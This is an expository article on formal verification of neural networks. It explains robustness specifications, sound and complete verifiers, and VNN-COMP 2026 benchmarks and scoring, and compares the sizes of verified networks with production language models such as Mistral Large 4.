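# Verified neural networks and production language models: the gap in size and architecture

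## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the field of computer science concerned with proving mathematically how a trained neural network behaves. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs, and looks for a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set. The idea comes from software verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to Alan Turing's 1949 proof for a routine that computes factorials. Work on verifying neural networks began with controllers for autonomous systems and widened after researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer.

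Since 2020, research groups have compared their verifiers at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The networks in it are mostly small, with simple architectures. The language models that companies offer to the public are far larger and use a different architecture, the transformer. Size and architecture are separate obstacles for a verifier, and either could matter more.

Verifying a neural network means proving that a claim holds for every input the claim covers, whereas testing only checks the network's outputs on chosen inputs. One failed test refutes the claim, but passing tests can't prove it unless they include every input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the image has up to 3 to the power of 3,072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits, which is far too many to test.

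A more sophisticated search can still miss inputs that violate a property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which every stated property is false. Its designers placed some of the inputs that violate these properties where projected gradient descent, a standard search that follows the slope of the network's output towards a wrong answer, tends to miss them. Someone who relied on that search alone could easily mistake a false property for a true one.

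### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the result, and the hidden layers lie between them. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are called the network's parameters.

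The most important activation function in verification is ReLU (rectified linear unit). It returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Another common choice is the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Without activation functions, a network with many layers could compute no more than a network with one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

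Three types of network recur in this subject.

- **Feed-forward network.** Data pass once through a fixed series of layers, from input to output. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, define it as an alternation of weighted sums and activation functions. Convolutional networks, which apply the same few weights to every patch of an image, also belong here.
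- **Recurrent network.** It reads a sequence one element at a time and combines each new element with a state carried over from the step before, using the same weights at every step. The loop runs exactly as often as the input is long. As Albarghouthi explains, one can therefore unroll it, for a sentence of n words, into a loop-free network with n copies of the repeated part.
- **Transformer.** It takes in the elements of a sequence together, and in each layer an operation called attention gives every element a weighted mixture of information from the elements available to it. The weights of that mixture are not fixed parameters: the network computes them afresh from each input, by multiplying input-dependent numbers and then applying softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn scores into positive shares that add up to one. Today's large language models are mostly transformers that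 assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word.

### Specifications and local robustness

A specification has the form "for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y", where f is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as the implication "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where the precondition P defines the allowed inputs and the postcondition Q defines the acceptable outputs.

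ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is an example. Its networks advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Each network takes five measurements, including distance, angles and speeds, and scores five possible advisories. Its advice is the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A verifier receives this as an interval for each of the five measurements and a comparison between output scores. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote the original properties, and they were probably the only people who could have.

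For most tasks, such as recognizing a cat in a picture, nobody can write down mathematically what counts as a correct answer. Albarghouthi therefore calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic for deep learning. Researchers can still state particular properties that a good network should have. They have mostly studied local robustness, which means that no input within a stated distance of a given input changes the network's answer.

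Take an image c that the network assigns to class k, and a number ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any single input. The two sets are then:

- X contains every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for each input i;
- Y contains every output in which the score of class k exceeds the score of every other class.

For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 lets each of the 784 pixels independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the scale. Verifiers treat brightness as a real number, so X is infinite. For networks that output a quantity instead of a class, Cordeiro and colleagues give a version with a second constant, δ (delta), in which a change of at most ε in the input may change the output by at most δ.

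The property covers only the surroundings of one input, so a proof for one photograph does not carry over to the next. It also does not require the answer to be right, since a network can be robust around an image it misclassifies. The property is attractive because it needs no expert knowledge of the task and because ordinary training data cannot establish it. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, it covers inputs that are not in any data set.

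### Two small proofs by hand

Consider a network with a single neuron, no activation function and three parameters:

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

Let X contain all pairs in which both inputs lie in [0, 0.1], and let the claim be that f(x) is positive for every x in X. Because f rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, it is smallest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. We can therefore prove the claim for all of the infinitely many pairs in X with one evaluation of f and the signs of two weights.

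ReLU spoils this shortcut. A network with one input x, again in [0, 0.1], and two hidden neurons might compute

h(x) = ReLU(x − 0.05) + ReLU(0.05 − x)

The network h has seven parameters, counting an output bias of zero. Suppose the claim is that h(x) is positive throughout the interval. The claim is false at exactly one point, x = 0.05, where both ReLUs return zero and so does h. Testing the two ends of the interval would miss this point, since h equals 0.05 at both, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss it too.

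We can find the minimum by splitting the inputs into two cases. When x is at least 0.05, the second ReLU is off and h(x) = x − 0.05, which is smallest at x = 0.05. When x is at most 0.05, the first ReLU is off and h(x) = 0.05 − x, which is also smallest at x = 0.05. The function is linear within each case, so the argument from the first example works again. This takes a minute with two neurons, but every further ReLU that can be either on or off within the input set may double the number of cases.

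### Proven, falsified, undecided

A verifier proves a property by establishing that it holds for every input in X. A counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, falsifies the property, as x = 0.05 did above. Competition results often call these two outcomes "unsat" and "sat", because the question is given to the tools as a search for a counterexample. "Unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds. A verifier may also time out, or stop early and report "unknown", and in both cases the property may still be true or false.

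A verifier is sound if it never labels a false property as proven, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete. They replace the exact range of the network's outputs with a wider range that is easier to compute and certain to contain the exact one. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations of network decisions, explains that if the wider range satisfies the condition, so does the network, but if it does not, the verifier can only return "don't know". For example, a rough method applied to f above might establish only that f(x) ≥ −0.1, which is correct but doesn't show whether f is positive. A bound of 0.2 would show that it is, despite being lower than the exact minimum of 0.4.

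A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, which users do not have. In the original ACAS Xu experiments, each problem took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

A sound verifier's proof may not hold for the running software, because the proof usually concerns an idealised function on real numbers, whereas a computer rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the difference between a full-precision model and its deployed form, and reports misleading every sound verifier its authors knew of.

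### How VNN-COMP 2026 ran

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results of the seventh competition, which took place in Lisbon in July 2026 with thirteen tools. The tools compete on instances, each made up of one network, one specification and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, for example one image classifier with a hundred different images. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks with a total of 3,618 instances. The participants divided the benchmarks by vote into a regular and an extended track.

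Each benchmark's proposer sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, so each gets 116 seconds. The safeNLP benchmark, on sentence classification, has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each. In the published figures, LinearizeNN, on an aircraft taxiing controller, exceeded the cap with 15.0 hours, and ml4acopf, on electrical power flow, exceeded it with 11.5 hours. The results mainly show what the tools can do within seconds or minutes, and with more time the tools may solve instances that none of them solved in 2026.

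A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, with no bonus for finishing before the time limit. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels fifteen correct answers. On ACAS Xu, the tool nnenum gave 183 correct answers and one wrong one, for 1,680 points, and finished behind a tool with 177 correct answers and no wrong ones.

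The penalty falls hardest on tools that guess. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation there. Its own description calls this method unsound. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it answered 19 of 21 instances correctly and two incorrectly, and ended with minus 110 points. For the overall ranking, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

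The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines. Each team chose among three types of comparable cost:

| Machine | Processor cores (virtual) | Main memory | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | no GPU |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | 24 GB |

Ten of the thirteen tools used the g5 machine, so 24 GB was the most GPU memory available to any of them.

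The leading tools on both tracks were α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN comes from a team at the University of Illinois, and PyRAT comes from the French research institute CEA-List. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. On the regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample.

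## How many parameters verified networks have, and how many production models have

The two networks in the hand proofs had three and seven parameters. Larger fully connected networks also have one weight per connection and one bias per neuron outside the input layer. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, has 13,305 parameters. The first hidden layer has 300 (5 × 50 weights and 50 biases), each of the other five hidden layers has 2,550 (50 × 50 weights and 50 biases), and the output layer has 255 (50 × 5 weights and 5 biases). This network is small by VNN-COMP standards, though not one of the smallest.

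### The networks of VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner and colleagues give sizes for most of the 30 benchmarks of 2026. The table orders the benchmarks by the size of the largest network in each, with k for thousand and M for million. The inputs column shows roughly how many numbers a network takes as input. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

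| Benchmark and task | Parameters | Architecture | Inputs | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone controller | 275 | fully connected, ReLU | 6 | 80 |
| cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 1k–4k | fully connected, residual, ReLU | 2–6 | 12 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4k | fully connected, ReLU | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13k | fully connected, ReLU | 5 | 186 |
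| SAT ReLU, logic formulas with known answers | 100–35k | fully connected, ReLU | 2–100 | 100 |
| ViT, image classification | 68k–76k | vision transformer | 3,072 | 200 |
| CCTSDB, object detection | 100k | convolutional, residual, ReLU, max pooling | 2 | 39 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 203k | mixed, with vision transformer parts | 4 | 60 |
| Collins RUL CNN, remaining life of aircraft parts | 60k–262k | convolutional, ReLU | 400–800 | 62 |
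| Relusplitter, older problems made harder | 13k–625k | fully connected and convolutional, ReLU | 5–3k | 120 |
| ml4acopf, electrical power flow | 4k–680k | ReLU, sigmoid, trigonometric functions | 22–402 | 69 |
| Dist Shift, distorted handwritten digits | 342k–855k | fully connected, ReLU and sigmoid | 792 | 72 |
| CORA, image classification | 575k–1.1M | fully connected, ReLU | 784 or 3,072 | 180 |
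| MalBeWare, malware classification | 102k–1.5M | fully connected and convolutional, ReLU | 4k | 150 |
| SoundnessBench, hidden counterexamples | 1.7M | fully connected and convolutional, ReLU | 12k | 60 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | 905k–1.8M | convolutional, mostly two-valued weights | 2.7k–12k | 45 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8M | convolutional, residual, max pooling, squares | 1.2M | 6 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6M | convolutional, residual, ReLU | 9,408 | 200 |
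| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5M–3.8M | convolutional, residual, ReLU | 3,072 | 200 |
| MetaRoom, indoor object recognition | 466k–7.4M | convolutional, ReLU | 5,376 | 100 |
| NN4Sys, databases and video streaming | 33k–37M | fully connected and convolutional, ReLU and sigmoid | 1–308 | 194 |
| TLL Verify Bench, random lattice functions | 17k–67M | fully connected, ReLU | 2 | 32 |
| cGAN, image generation | 500k–68M | convolutional and vision transformer | 5 | 21 |
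| VGGNet16, image classification | 138M | convolutional, ReLU, max pooling | 150,528 | 18 |
| YOLO, object detection | no reliable figure | convolutional, residual, ReLU and sigmoid | 8,112 | 72 |

The organisers' overview lists YOLO with 22k to 37M parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. The input range cannot be right, because YOLO's proposers describe a network that reads colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The NN4Sys row has the same upper limit on parameters and the same input range, so somebody probably copied the figures from one row to the other. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) has the same entry, so the error dates from at least two years before the overview. The proposers replaced the main part of the original YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network, but they give no parameter count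 for the result.

The overview also puts seven benchmarks, including VGGNet16 and ViT, in the extended track, while the list of tracks and instances puts them in the regular track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* has the same table with the same sizes, and there it matches that year's division into 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers evidently reused the table without updating it, so the newer list is the better source for the tracks.

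This is also why five benchmarks new in 2026 have no size figure. One, Challenging Certified Training, consists of six convolutional image classifiers. Two others are variants of ACAS Xu, and their networks are presumably about as small as the originals. The remaining two, on adaptive cruise control and "Smart Turn Multimodal", have no published description yet. The five benchmarks make up 260 of the 3,618 instances.

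The listed sizes of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have also changed. When the networks were first included in 2022, they were listed at 10.1, 15.2 and 14.4 million parameters. They are now listed at 2.5, 3.8 and 3.6 million, almost exactly a quarter of the earlier figures. A parameter in the usual 32-bit format takes four bytes, so the older figures are probably file sizes in megabytes that someone entered as parameter counts.

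### Where the bulk of the benchmarks lies

Excluding YOLO, 24 benchmarks have a usable size figure. The largest network has fewer than a million parameters in twelve of them, between 1.1 and 7.4 million in eight, and more than ten million in only four. The median size of these largest networks is about one million parameters.

The individual instances are skewed further towards small networks. Benchmarks in which no network reaches a million parameters supply 2,080 of the 3,618 instances, or 57%. More than half of these come from safeNLP, whose networks each have 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. VGGNet16 supplies 18 instances, or 0.5% of the total. An overall count of solved instances therefore mostly reflects performance on small networks.

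Three of the four benchmarks above ten million parameters are large partly because of how their designers packaged them. The lattice networks in TLL Verify Bench naturally consist of several parallel paths, but many tools accept only fully connected networks, so the designer stacked the paths into one. This fills the weight matrices with zeros, which still count as parameters. NN4Sys uses a single larger network in place of a tree of small networks that look up database entries, because the tools could not handle switching between the small ones. cGAN joins an image generator to a second network that judges the generated image, and the two are verified together. Only the fourth, VGGNet16, is a well-known network in its standard form.

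With transformers, the designers reduced the size instead, most clearly in the ViT benchmark. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this benchmark and deliberately made its two networks shallow and narrow, with two and three layers and three attention heads each (attention heads are attention operations that run side by side in a layer). The team also replaced the usual normalisation step, which rescales the values inside the network, with a simpler one. cGAN and LinearizeNN also include vision transformers, but the overview does not separate their sizes from those of the convolutional networks, so it is unclear how large the largest transformer in the competition is.

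safeNLP is the benchmark closest in subject to language models. Its sentences include questions asking a chatbot whether it is human. A large separate network, the language model Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that reads this list.

### The largest and the typical network since 2020

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact size of the largest network for 2020 to 2022. The overviews of later years also allow a comparison of typical sizes. The last column of the next table shows the median, across scored benchmarks, of the size of each benchmark's largest network, excluding the doubtful YOLO figure.

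| Year | Scored benchmarks | Largest network | Median of the benchmarks' largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 855,600 | below 0.9M |
| 2021 | 8 | 42,059,431 (sparse) | no full list |
| 2022 | 12 | 138,356,520 | no full list |
| 2023 | 10 | 138M | 1.3M |
| 2024 | 20 | 138M | 1.1M |
| 2025 | 25 | 138M | 1.0M |
| 2026 | 30 | 138M | 1.0M (24 benchmarks) |

The first competition had five benchmarks, built from ACAS Xu and two standard collections of small images. A year later, the largest network was 49 times as big, though it was sparse, meaning that most of its weights were zero. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed VGGNet16, which entered in 2022, specifically to increase the size of the networks being analyzed. In two years, the largest network had grown about 160-fold, and the deepest had gone from 8 layers to 27.

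Among benchmarks with a listed size, the largest network size has not increased since then, and VGGNet16 has been the largest network in five consecutive competitions. If the growth of the first two years had continued, the largest network of 2026 would have had more than three trillion parameters. That was never a realistic forecast, since two proposals account for the whole rise, but it illustrates how abruptly the growth stopped.

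The typical network has not grown either. The median size fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, because most of the benchmarks added to the competition were small or medium-sized. They introduced new tasks, such as malware classification and safety certificates for controllers, as well as problems designed to expose faulty verifiers.

The tools may be able to load networks bigger than VGGNet16, since the competition includes only networks that someone chose to propose. Voting did not keep larger ones out in the last three years, because every proposed benchmark received at least one vote and was scored. But Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid tasks so hard that no participant can solve a single instance, or so easy that every tool solves them all. Network sizes in the competition thus reflect what proposers expect the tools to manage within a few hours of computing. What the tools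 have proved about VGGNet16 depends heavily on how much of the image may change, so the network is a weaker sign of progress than its size suggests.

### Production models with published sizes

Production language models start well above this ceiling. Mistral Large 4, an October 2026 model from the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Only 49 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit).

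The difference between the two figures comes from a design called a mixture of experts. Some layers of such a model contain many sub-networks, called experts, and another small network selects only a few of them to process each token. The model therefore needs much less computation than its full size suggests, although the unused experts still have to be in memory.

A verifier can leave out the inactive experts only if it can show that the model selects the same experts for all allowed inputs. Otherwise, it has to consider every expert that an allowed input could reach, because two inputs that differ only slightly may go to different experts. The total parameter count is therefore a safer measure of what a proof may involve than the active count, which is a fair measure of the work in a single run of the model.

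Several other developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have published parameter counts of the same order of magnitude as that of Mistral's model. The next table compares these counts with the 138 million parameters of VGGNet16.

| Model | Developer and release | Total parameters | Active per token | Total relative to VGGNet16 | Weights at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
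| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 7,600 times | 2.1 TB |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 7,200 times | 2.0 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 4,800 times | 1.3 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 405 billion | all | 2,900 times | 0.8 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta, July 2024 | 8 billion | all | 58 times | 16 GB |

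The two Llama models have no experts and use all their parameters for every token. The smaller one is a general-purpose language model that runs on a single good graphics card and has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Mistral Large 4. A verifier that could handle networks 60 times the size of VGGNet16 could handle that many parameters, but the model's architecture would still be an obstacle.

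OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no parameter counts for their leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size. OpenAI and Google do publish the sizes of their smaller open-weight models. Outside estimates of the undisclosed sizes circulate, but nobody can check them. The size gap between verified networks and the most widely used models could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between verified networks and Mistral Large 4.

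### The size of the gap

Mistral Large 4 has about 7,600 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, or about 355 times as many counting only its active parameters. But VGGNet16 is a convolutional image classifier. The larger of the two ViT networks, which shares the transformer architecture, has 76,000 parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has about 14 million times as many. The median benchmark has roughly one million parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has about a million times as many.

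The figure of 14 million is a better indication of the current state of transformer verification than the figure of 7,600, because it compares networks of the same general kind. But it somewhat overstates the gap, because the ViT networks' designers kept them small so that several tools could attempt the benchmark within 100 seconds per instance, and cGAN may well contain larger transformers.

Developers commonly store a language model's parameters in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per parameter. In that format, the weights of Mistral Large 4 occupy 2.1 terabytes (2,100 gigabytes), whereas the largest GPU in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing the weights alone would take 88 such GPUs. The competition machine with the most main memory, 256 gigabytes, could hold about an eighth of the model. Compressing each parameter to four bits, as many users of open-weight models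 do, would reduce the total to about 525 gigabytes, still 22 times what the GPU can hold. Compression would also change the network, so a proof about the compressed version would not automatically apply to the original.

These figures are minimums. α,β-CROWN calculates with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and at that precision the weights would take 4.2 or 8.4 terabytes. A verifier also has to store the bounds it computes, which can take far more memory than the weights. For example, VGGNet16's weights take about 0.55 gigabytes in 32-bit format, a little over 2% of the 24-gigabyte GPU's memory. Brix and colleagues still count networks of this size among the open challenges when many inputs may change at once, because the large number of neurons requires particularly memory-efficient software.

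By the same calculation, the weights of a small language model such as Llama 3.1 8B take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they would fit on the 2026 competition's GPU with 8 gigabytes to spare. The difficulty would be computing bounds tight enough to prove something and finding the memory to store them.

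## Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

A verifier's running time is roughly the number of cases it examines multiplied by the time each case takes. More parameters make each case slower and use more memory, but they have little direct effect on the number of cases. That number depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable, which depends on how many inputs may change, how far they may change, how deep the network is and how its developers trained it.

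Results from the 2026 competition show that difficulty does not always increase with size. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but none of the 68 true properties in LSNC-ReLU, whose network has 275 parameters. PyRAT had an average of 20 minutes for each VGGNet16 instance and about 27 seconds for each LSNC-ReLU instance. This explains part of the difference, though 27 seconds is a long time for calculations with 275 parameters.

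### Stable and unstable neurons

A ReLU is stable if its input keeps the same sign for every allowed input to the network. It then either always passes its input on unchanged or always returns zero, so a verifier can treat it as a linear function. If its input can be either negative or positive, the ReLU is unstable and the verifier may have to consider both cases. With k unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^k combinations of on and off, which is about a thousand for 10 ReLUs, a million for 20 and 10^30 for 100. Stable ReLUs add no cases, so a network with ten million of them and no unstable ones is a single linear function on the allowed inputs, and a verifier can find its minimum from the signs of its weights.

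Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) give a general rule for piecewise-linear activation functions in *Clip-and-Verify*. If each of U unstable neurons has at most K linear pieces, there are at most K^U combinations of pieces, and an exact verifier that works by choosing pieces must check all of them in the worst case. ReLU has two pieces, so proving that ten ReLUs previously counted as unstable are stable reduces the worst case by a factor of 1,024.

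Most proofs need far fewer cases than the worst case, partly because many combinations of on and off ReLUs cannot occur. In the earlier example h(x) = ReLU(x − 0.05) + ReLU(0.05 − x), only two of the four combinations matter, because exactly one ReLU is on at every x except 0.05. A verifier can also stop splitting as soon as its bounds prove the claim.

The verification problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as a large family of search problems for which no known method is always fast. Each network in the SAT ReLU benchmark encodes a logical formula with up to 100 variables, and a counterexample corresponds to an assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula. The networks have at most 35,000 parameters, and their difficulty comes from the formula. Four tools still solved all 100 instances in 2026, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can have many manageable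 instances.

### How the specification changes the problem

A neuron can be stable under one specification and unstable under another. If the allowed inputs to h are [0.06, 0.1] instead of [0, 0.1], the first ReLU is always on and the second is always off. The network still has seven parameters, but the verifier no longer has to split any neuron into cases.

For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the effect is easy to calculate. If input i may move by εᵢ in either direction and the neuron gives it the weight wᵢ, the neuron's own input may move by

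|w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + … + |wₙ|εₙ

in either direction. Each input that may change adds a term, and larger changes make each term larger. The wider the resulting range, the more likely it is to include zero, which makes the neuron unstable.

Depth matters because a verifier computes each layer's bounds from those of earlier layers, so imprecision accumulates. Suppose two neurons both equal x, for x in [0, 0.1]. A verifier that stores only an interval for each neuron will calculate that their difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1, although it is always zero. It then has to treat a ReLU that receives this difference as unstable. The leading tools avoid this error by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs, but they still lose precision at unstable ReLUs. Loose bounds in one layer therefore tend to make more neurons in the next layer appear unstable.

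### VGGNet16: one changed pixel or all of them

VGGNet16 shows how different parameter and neuron counts can be. In the standard design, the first layer has 64 filters, each a set of weights for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. These filters and their biases have only 1,792 parameters, but the network applies them at each of 224 by 224 positions, which gives 3.2 million neurons. The three fully connected layers at the end hold about 124 million parameters, or 89% of the total, but have only 8,192 ReLUs. The whole network has about 13.6 million ReLUs, almost all of them in the convolutional layers, which hold the other 11% of the parameters.

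The number of ReLUs that can be unstable depends on the specification. Changing a single pixel affects at most nine positions of each first-layer filter, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others keep fixed values, so they are stable. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but the verification problem remains much smaller than the network. If the entire image may change, any of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs could be unstable.

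The benchmark's properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, so it must have proved at least one in which every input value may change. Vibecheck proved 16, and NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, proved 15, the same number as PyRAT.

The significance of this result depends on the size of the changes. With a small enough ε, nearly all neurons stay stable even if every input value can change. The benchmark's description does not give the values of ε or the number of instances of each kind, but anyone can work out both from the public specification files. The results show that current tools can load a network of 138 million parameters, compute bounds for it and prove some properties within minutes, but not that they could prove it robust to changes of the size researchers usually consider for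 small image classifiers.

### Lattice networks: many parameters and two inputs

The networks in TLL Verify Bench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, each between −2 and 2. Each network computes at most 64 linear functions of these inputs, takes the minimum within selected groups of them, and outputs the maximum of those minimums. A linear function of two inputs has three coefficients, so 192 coefficients and a list of the groups would fully describe even the largest network. The verifier must determine whether the output stays above or below a randomly chosen number.

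Five tools solved all 32 instances in 2026, 20 by proof and 12 by counterexample. One of them, SobolBox, is unsound. Its sampling works well here because a computer can cover a square densely with points.

A sound verifier also benefits from few inputs, because it can then divide the input set directly. If the input set is a square, cutting each side into 100 parts gives 10,000 small squares, and the network is close to linear on most of them. For a colour image with 3,072 inputs, even halving each input's range would give 2^3,072 boxes. The number of inputs also limits how many on-off combinations of ReLUs can occur. With two inputs, each first-layer ReLU switches along a straight line, and k lines divide a plane into at most 1 + k + k(k−1)/2 regions. For 50 ReLUs that is 1,276 regions, compared with about 10^15 combinations if each ReLU could switch independently.

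*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes FastBATLLNN, a specialised verifier that exploits the structure of lattice networks. It accepts only these networks and simple limits on their outputs. For a fixed number of inputs, its running time grows as a power of the number of neurons, rather than at a rate that can double it with each added neuron.

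### Small networks that need a large search

LSNC-ReLU concerns the controller of a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The goal is to prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the drone, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If this number falls at every step from every state in a suitable region, the controller will bring the drone to rest from anywhere in that region. The six inputs describe the drone's state, and the verifier has to cover large parts of the region rather than a small area around one point.

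α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances in 2026. PyRAT found 8 counterexamples and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, found 9, and neither proved a single property.

Zhou and colleagues counted the subproblems that α,β-CROWN had to examine on an earlier version of this benchmark, which still used the drone's equations of motion rather than a small ReLU network that approximates them. The 40 instances required 142 million subproblems, or about 3.6 million each. ACAS Xu required about 52,000 per proven property. NN4Sys, with networks of up to 37 million parameters, required about 23,000.

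The 142 million subproblems took only 115 seconds, because a GPU can process more than a million of them per second if the network is tiny. But for one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing all bounds can take ten seconds per subproblem. Size therefore does matter, because it limits how many subproblems a verifier can examine in the time available. A proof about a very large network has to succeed with few splits or none.

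The number of subproblems also depends on the method. *Clip-and-Verify* discards parts of the input set that earlier bounds have settled and uses what remains to tighten the bounds inside the network. On the Lyapunov benchmark, this reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, to 5.3 million. The running time fell less sharply, to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took more work. On a harder drone task, α,β-CROWN did not finish within the three-day limit without *Clip-and-Verify*. It needed 2.6 billion subproblems and 58 hours with the less thorough of the method's two variants, and 1.1 billion and 22 hours with the more thorough one.

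The next table compares seven benchmarks of 2026, ordered by the size of their largest network. The time limits are averages.

| Benchmark | Largest network (parameters) | Inputs | Seconds per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 27 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13k | 5 | 116 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | 76k | 3,072 | 100 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
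| Traffic Signs Recognition | 1.8M | up to 12k | 480 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8M | 3,072 | 100 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 67M | 2 | 600 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138M | 150,528 | 1,200 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The share of solved instances does not fall as networks get larger, but this share is an imperfect measure of difficulty because the people who propose benchmarks choose the instances. The α,β-CROWN team left out ViT and CIFAR-100 instances that a quick calculation of bounds could prove, which lowers the success rates on these benchmarks.

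Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately simple baseline. The tool searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the property with bounds for the whole input set, without splitting that set into cases. It proved 120 of the 121 true properties of the malware classifiers, which have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters, but only 54 of 139 for the much smaller ACAS Xu networks.

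### The same function in a harder form

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen designed ReluSplitter to make existing verification problems harder. It takes a network and a property and produces a new network with more unstable neurons. The new network computes the same function, so the answer to the verification question stays the same.

A simple identity shows how such a rewrite is possible. For any numbers z and τ (tau),

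z = τ + ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z)

Any number z can be written as τ + ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z). If z is larger than τ, the second ReLU is zero and the expression is τ + (z − τ), which equals z. If z is smaller, the first ReLU is zero and the expression is τ − (τ − z), which also equals z. Suppose z is the input of a stable ReLU and ranges from 1 to 3. Writing z in this form with τ = 2 adds two ReLUs whose inputs range from −1 to 1, so both are unstable. Doing this for ten stable neurons would add 20 unstable ones, which have about a million combinations of on and off. Only 1,024 of these could occur over any range of values, because the two ReLUs in a pair are never both on, but the verifier would have to derive this.

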